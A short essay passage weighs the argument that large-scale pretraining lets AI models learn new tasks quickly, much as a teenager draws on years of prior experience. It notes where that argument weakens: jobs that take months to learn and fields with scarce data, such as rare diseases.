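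Defenders of large models can reply that, before the 20 hours begin, the teenager has already spent some 17 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Similarly, a model trained on trillions of tokens can learn a new game from very little experience, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. On this view, expensive training makes fast learning possible, and it has to happen only once because every copy of the model starts with the result.

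This reply is strong when the new task resembles something in the training data, or when everything the model needs to learn fits in its prompt. It is weaker for a job that takes months to learn, where a person's early mistakes change how they handle later cases. It also doesn't help much in fields with very little data. A hospital that has seen forty patients with a rare disease can't get data on a million more by buying chips.
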